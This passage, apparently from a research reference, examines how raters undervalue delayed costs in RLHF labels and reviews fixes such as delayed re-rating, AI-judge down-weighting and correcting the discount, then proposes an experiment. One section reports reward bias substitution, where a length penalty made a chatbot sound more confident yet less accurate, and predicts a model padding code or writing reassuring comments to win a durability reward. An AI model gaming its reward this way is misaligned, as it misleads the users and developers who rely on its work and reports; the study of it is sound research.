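*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes a small trial that asked people to rate their chatbot conversations twice. Eight participants installed a browser extension that collected their first ratings. When an email on a similar topic later appeared in their Gmail, the extension showed them the conversation and asked for new ratings. It recorded 182 conversations in two weeks, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 of those 71 cases and rose in 8. Trust was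 the only measure with a statistically significant change. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

Participants mostly attributed their new ratings to what they had since tried or checked, which fits the misprediction view. But two days is too short for most delayed costs to appear, and 69% of the conversations concerned homework. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made them warier of the chatbot's praise, but the trial had no comparison group to measure this effect. Participants received $40 to $100 each, or roughly $5 to $11 for each new rating.

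The timing of the second question matters too. A present-biased user who rates change A in the middle of the repair may be too harsh, because the repair is now the immediate event and the free afternoon is in the past. Asking a week after the repair would be fairer. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue for tracking how AI systems change their users over long periods and using the results in alignment. That would work for users, but paid annotators would have nothing new to report unless someone told them what happened.

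Simulating outcomes avoids waiting for real ones, as Liang and colleagues showed with their shopping chatbot. A product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulator for code would have to predict how fast a database will grow and who will edit the program next.

Stating the delayed cost in the rating form is easier if somebody already knows it, for example from the repair history of similar changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports an experiment in which 124 people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a delivery game. One group also saw how far each clip fell short of the best possible play, a figure that took account of the points still available after the clip ended. Their choices followed this figure more closely than those of people who saw only the clips, although nobody had told them to use it.

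Another group saw the points earned within each clip, and their choices moved towards that figure instead. Raters may therefore give weight to whatever number the form displays. A form that showed only the hours saved today could make raters neglect later costs even more. The game involved no real delay, so the experiment can't show whether raters would discount a stated repair because it would come later.

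### Criteria set in advance and stakes in the result

Raters can also decide how to weigh later costs before they see any outputs. A team might agree at the planning stage that an hour of later repair counts as much as an hour saved today. On delivery day, the rater would estimate the hours saved and the hours of repair, and the form would calculate the net time saved. This would stop β from affecting the comparison, but estimating the repair time would still take effort.

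The delivery-game researchers tested a related method, teaching people to calculate one of the two figures before comparing clips. Both kinds of training changed people's choices, with ten people in each group. When the researchers repeated the training and then switched to a different game, people who had learned to add up points within the clip continued to do so, but those who had learned to account for later points showed no effect. The second group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Teaching annotators to look ahead may therefore work on familiar tasks and fail on new ones. Rewording the question takes less effort than training, but it had a significant effect only in some settings.

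Few raters are likely to volunteer for strict rules. *Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps, 2023) examines contracts in which people agree to lose money if they fail at a goal. It cites studies in which only 12% of employees accepted such a contract to exercise more, and only 11% of smokers accepted one to quit.

In one of their own experiments, 252 people worked on a tedious letter-finding task or chose the terms for someone else who did. Each mistake cost 25 cents, which went to an organisation the worker supported or, under the harsher contract, to one they opposed. The harsher contract was chosen by 4% of people choosing for themselves and 33% of those choosing for another person. The gap was between 11 and 13 percentage points in later experiments, and it disappeared when people chose for a close friend. Brimhall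 and colleagues found that people expected the harsher contract to work better on others than on themselves. If the same is true of rating, a project manager would set stricter criteria than annotators would set for themselves.

Giving annotators a stake in the result could be expensive. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, which the annotator values at $5, and one change in ten contains a problem that the check would find. Without present bias, the annotator would check if approving a bad change cost them at least $50 of a later bonus. With a β of 0.88, the average estimate for effort before correcting for unreported results, the amount rises to about $57, so most of it is due to the rarity of bad changes rather than present bias. A second reviewer who checked a random sample on the same day could make the penalty immediate, but would catch only problems that are already visible. The bonus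 should also reward time saved, since annotators who could only lose money would reject every change that carried any risk.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the collection of ratings alone and use an AI judge to find labels that a bias may have influenced. Each label's weight is

weight = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with a D of 0.2 therefore keeps almost all its weight, one with a D of 0.5 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a D of 0.6 has almost none. The weight multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, so it acts as a separate label consistency κ for each label.

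Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not hyperbolic discounting. CogBias, which does include hyperbolic discounting, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) and has 1,000 test cases for each of 30 biases, all set in management decisions. Horter and colleagues used every bias in CogBias except stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias.

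For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. In the main experiment, the simulated raters favoured the biased answer by 3 to 1. The researchers trained reward models on the resulting labels, used those models to fine-tune a small language model, Mistral-7B, and counted how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions. Before fine-tuning, it did so 42.4% of the time on CogBias. The table shows the results for different mixtures of labels.

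| Biased labels for each unbiased label | All labels weighted equally | Suspect labels given less weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

For the 3:1 mixture, accuracy on BRU was 49.2% with the method and about 10% without it. The method's result was also 8.3 points above the untrained model's, but this difference was not statistically significant with 21 test questions. The judge had to assess the chosen answer as well as the question, because weights based only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias gave no better accuracy on BRU than equal weights.

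The average result provides little evidence about hyperbolic discounting, which Horter and colleagues do not discuss separately. Results improved by over 80 percentage points on each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The test also differs from rating AI work. Malberg and colleagues offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then the same choice with both dates far in the future. An answerer who switches from the smaller reward to the larger one shows the bias. A label on only one of those choices can't show a switch, so a judge that sees only one may learn to prefer waiting in general.

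The method also depends on having some good labels. If biased labels outnumber good ones three to one, the judge has to find the good ones, and each needs more than three times the weight of a biased label to outvote the rest. If 99 labels in 100 were biased, each good label would need more than 99 times the weight.

If every rater has the same bias, there may be no good labels to find. Suppose all raters in the code example have a w of 0.74, so 57% vote for change A. The 43% who vote for B are equally biased and choose B only because people are inconsistent. If the judge flags every label as suspect and gives each a weight of 0.1, the reward model still ranks A first. With enough training, the score gap would grow from 0.27 to 2.7, because a model that treats raters as less consistent needs a larger gap to fit the same votes. If the judge flags only the votes for A, B could win, but its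 lead would depend on k and θ instead of the hours of repair.

Down-weighting is more promising when some raters notice the repair and others miss it, which can happen under the misprediction view. Even then, a judge that can recognise an overlooked repair could tell the raters about it instead.

### Whether correcting one bias creates another

Correcting one problem can also cause another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as they intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the share of open-ended trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

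This happens because reward models favour several features that tend to occur together. When a penalty lowers the reward for one, training can raise the score by increasing another. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence.

A penalty for quick fixes could have a similar effect. If the reward model judged durability by the amount of error handling, the chatbot might add pages of it, or write comments assuring the reader that the code will last. This is a prediction by analogy, since the experiment did not involve delayed costs. The model that Horter and colleagues fine-tuned could answer only A or B, so it had little opportunity to develop such behavior.

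Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias or gone too far. This is true even if the tester knows the true value of every answer, because the trained chatbot may write answers unlike those in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend training from at least two different starting models, examining what the trained chatbots write, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. To measure delayed costs, developers would also need to follow a sample of the new code and count the hours spent repairing it.

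### Dividing out the total weight

Developers can also estimate w and reverse the discount. The raters' score is b − w × c, so if developers know an output's immediate benefit b, they can subtract the score from b to get the discounted later cost, then divide by w to get the full cost c. For change A, b is 2.5 hours and the score is 0.27, so the discounted cost is 2.23 hours. Dividing by 0.74 gives about 3 hours, and the corrected score is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Change B scores 0, so it now ranks above change A.

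A wrong estimate of w can do as much harm as no correction. For example, change C also saves 2.5 hours but causes only 2 expected hours of repair in eight weeks, so it saves half an hour overall and developers should accept it. Raters with the same w count its repair as 1.49 hours. The table shows the corrected scores under different estimates of w, where a positive score means the change beats B.

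| Estimate of w | Corrected score of A (true value −0.5) | Corrected score of C (true value +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | +0.27 | +1.01 |
| 0.9 | +0.02 | +0.84 |
| 0.74 (correct) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.96 | −0.48 |
| 0.3 | −4.93 | −2.47 |

With an estimate of 0.9, the correction is too weak and A still wins. Lowering the estimate to 0.5 rejects A but also rejects C, which was worth having. Only estimates between about 0.6 and 0.89 reject A and keep C. Small errors in the ratings also grow when w is low. At a w of 0.12, an error of 0.1 hours in the score becomes an error of 0.83 hours in the estimated repair time.

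A safer correction avoids the division. If developers have tracked enough repairs to predict c directly, they can subtract the missing part of the cost, (1 − w) × c, from the raters' score. With the same wrong estimate of 0.5 for w, A scores 0.27 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.23 and C scores 1.01 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.01. Both decisions are still correct, though C barely passes.

Choices alone don't show what makes up w, which matters because w is more stable under some causes than others. Present bias would give all known later costs roughly the same w, so one correction could serve for most of them. Under misprediction, w might be near 1 for a licence with a visible expiry date and near 0 for a hidden memory leak. Dividing both measured costs by an average w of 0.5 would count the licence problem at about twice its true cost and still miss the leak. If annotators neglect whatever their instructions omit, w would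 change whenever someone rewrote the instructions.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism. A user with a deadline this afternoon may have good reason to accept three hours of work two months from now. Correcting a user's forecast when they would welcome the correction is easier to defend than overruling their choice of when to work.

### An experiment to separate the three views

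The design below is this reference's own proposal. Participants do data entry online in four sessions, the first today and the others 1, 8 and 26 weeks later. Everyone attends every session and does at least ten minutes of work in each, so choosing a different date for the work never saves them from having to log in. They receive most of their pay at the end, regardless of how much work they have done.

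An AI system writes pairs of small data-entry tools. One tool saves 20 minutes today but garbles some records, which somebody must correct on a fixed date. The other does neither. The corrections take 15 to 80 minutes, depending on the pair. Participants rate both tools on ordinary scales, with no scale for later work, and choose one. The researchers pick one of each participant's choices at random and carry it out. The longest correction a participant accepts gives their w. Someone who accepts up to 40 minutes of corrections to save 20 minutes has a w of 0.5.

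The same pairs of tools appear under conditions that differ in three ways:

- The corrections fall due today, immediately after the other work, or in 1, 8 or 26 weeks.
- The form either states the length and date of the corrections or leaves them out. If it leaves them out, participants can find them by spending ten minutes reading a log.
- The time saved and the corrections both belong either to the participant or to another participant. Keeping them together prevents anyone from saving their own time at someone else's expense.

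Each participant sees all four dates but belongs to one of four groups, defined by whether the form states the cost and by who bears it. The table gives the w that each view predicts for today and for 1, 8 and 26 weeks later, in that order.

| Group | Present bias | Misprediction | Judging for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, borne by the rater | 1, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73 | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.97 | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.97 |
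| Stated, borne by another | 1, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.39 |
| Unstated, borne by the rater | 0.50, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.29 | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.97 |
| Unstated, borne by another | 0.50, 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.39 |

Each column assumes only one explanation is true and δ is 0.95 a year. The present-bias column uses a β of 0.75 for one's own work and 0.97 for another person's, and assumes half the raters skip the log. The misprediction column assumes three in ten raters foresee an unstated cost. The last column assumes raters foresee every cost but give another person's later work a weight of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

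Only present bias predicts a sharp drop in w between today and next week when raters know they will do the corrections themselves. The 8-week and 26-week dates help distinguish present bias from hyperbolic discounting, under which w would keep falling. For the hyperbolic developer in the earlier example, it would fall to 0.56 at 26 weeks. Only the third view predicts that raters will neglect a stated cost to another person even when that cost is due today.

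Stating the cost should raise w under misprediction, but also under present bias, because raters no longer have to read the log to find it. To tell the two apart, the researchers would ask participants the day before how many logs they plan to read, then check whether they read fewer, as present bias predicts. Stating another person's cost might also make raters treat it as part of the job. If so, w should rise when the cost falls on another person and stay about the same when it falls on the rater, whereas under misprediction it should rise in both cases.

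The number of participants depends on how much β varies from person to person. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the individual estimates of β. Telling a β of 0.75 from one of 0.97 means detecting a d of 0.22. The last column of the table uses the lower present bias found in many experiments on effort.

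| Standard deviation of β | Participants per group, 0.75 against 0.97 | Participants per group, 0.88 against 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 485 |
| 0.8 | 208 | 1,241 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, the four groups would need 328 people in total, an average of 82 per group. If a quarter dropped out before week 26, the researchers would have to recruit about 440. Asking each person for several choices is worthwhile because it reduces the number of people needed. If each rater chose only once, between changes A and B with a κ of 1 per hour, 57% would choose A if β were 0.75 and 40% if β were 0.97. Detecting that difference would take about 145 people per group.

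If the true β for this kind of work is nearer 0.88, the full experiment would need about 2,600 recruits. A cheaper first stage could use only the two groups with stated costs and only the first two dates. If present bias is the cause, almost all of the drop should occur within that first week. Researchers would therefore have an answer in eight days and could then decide whether to run the longer delays.
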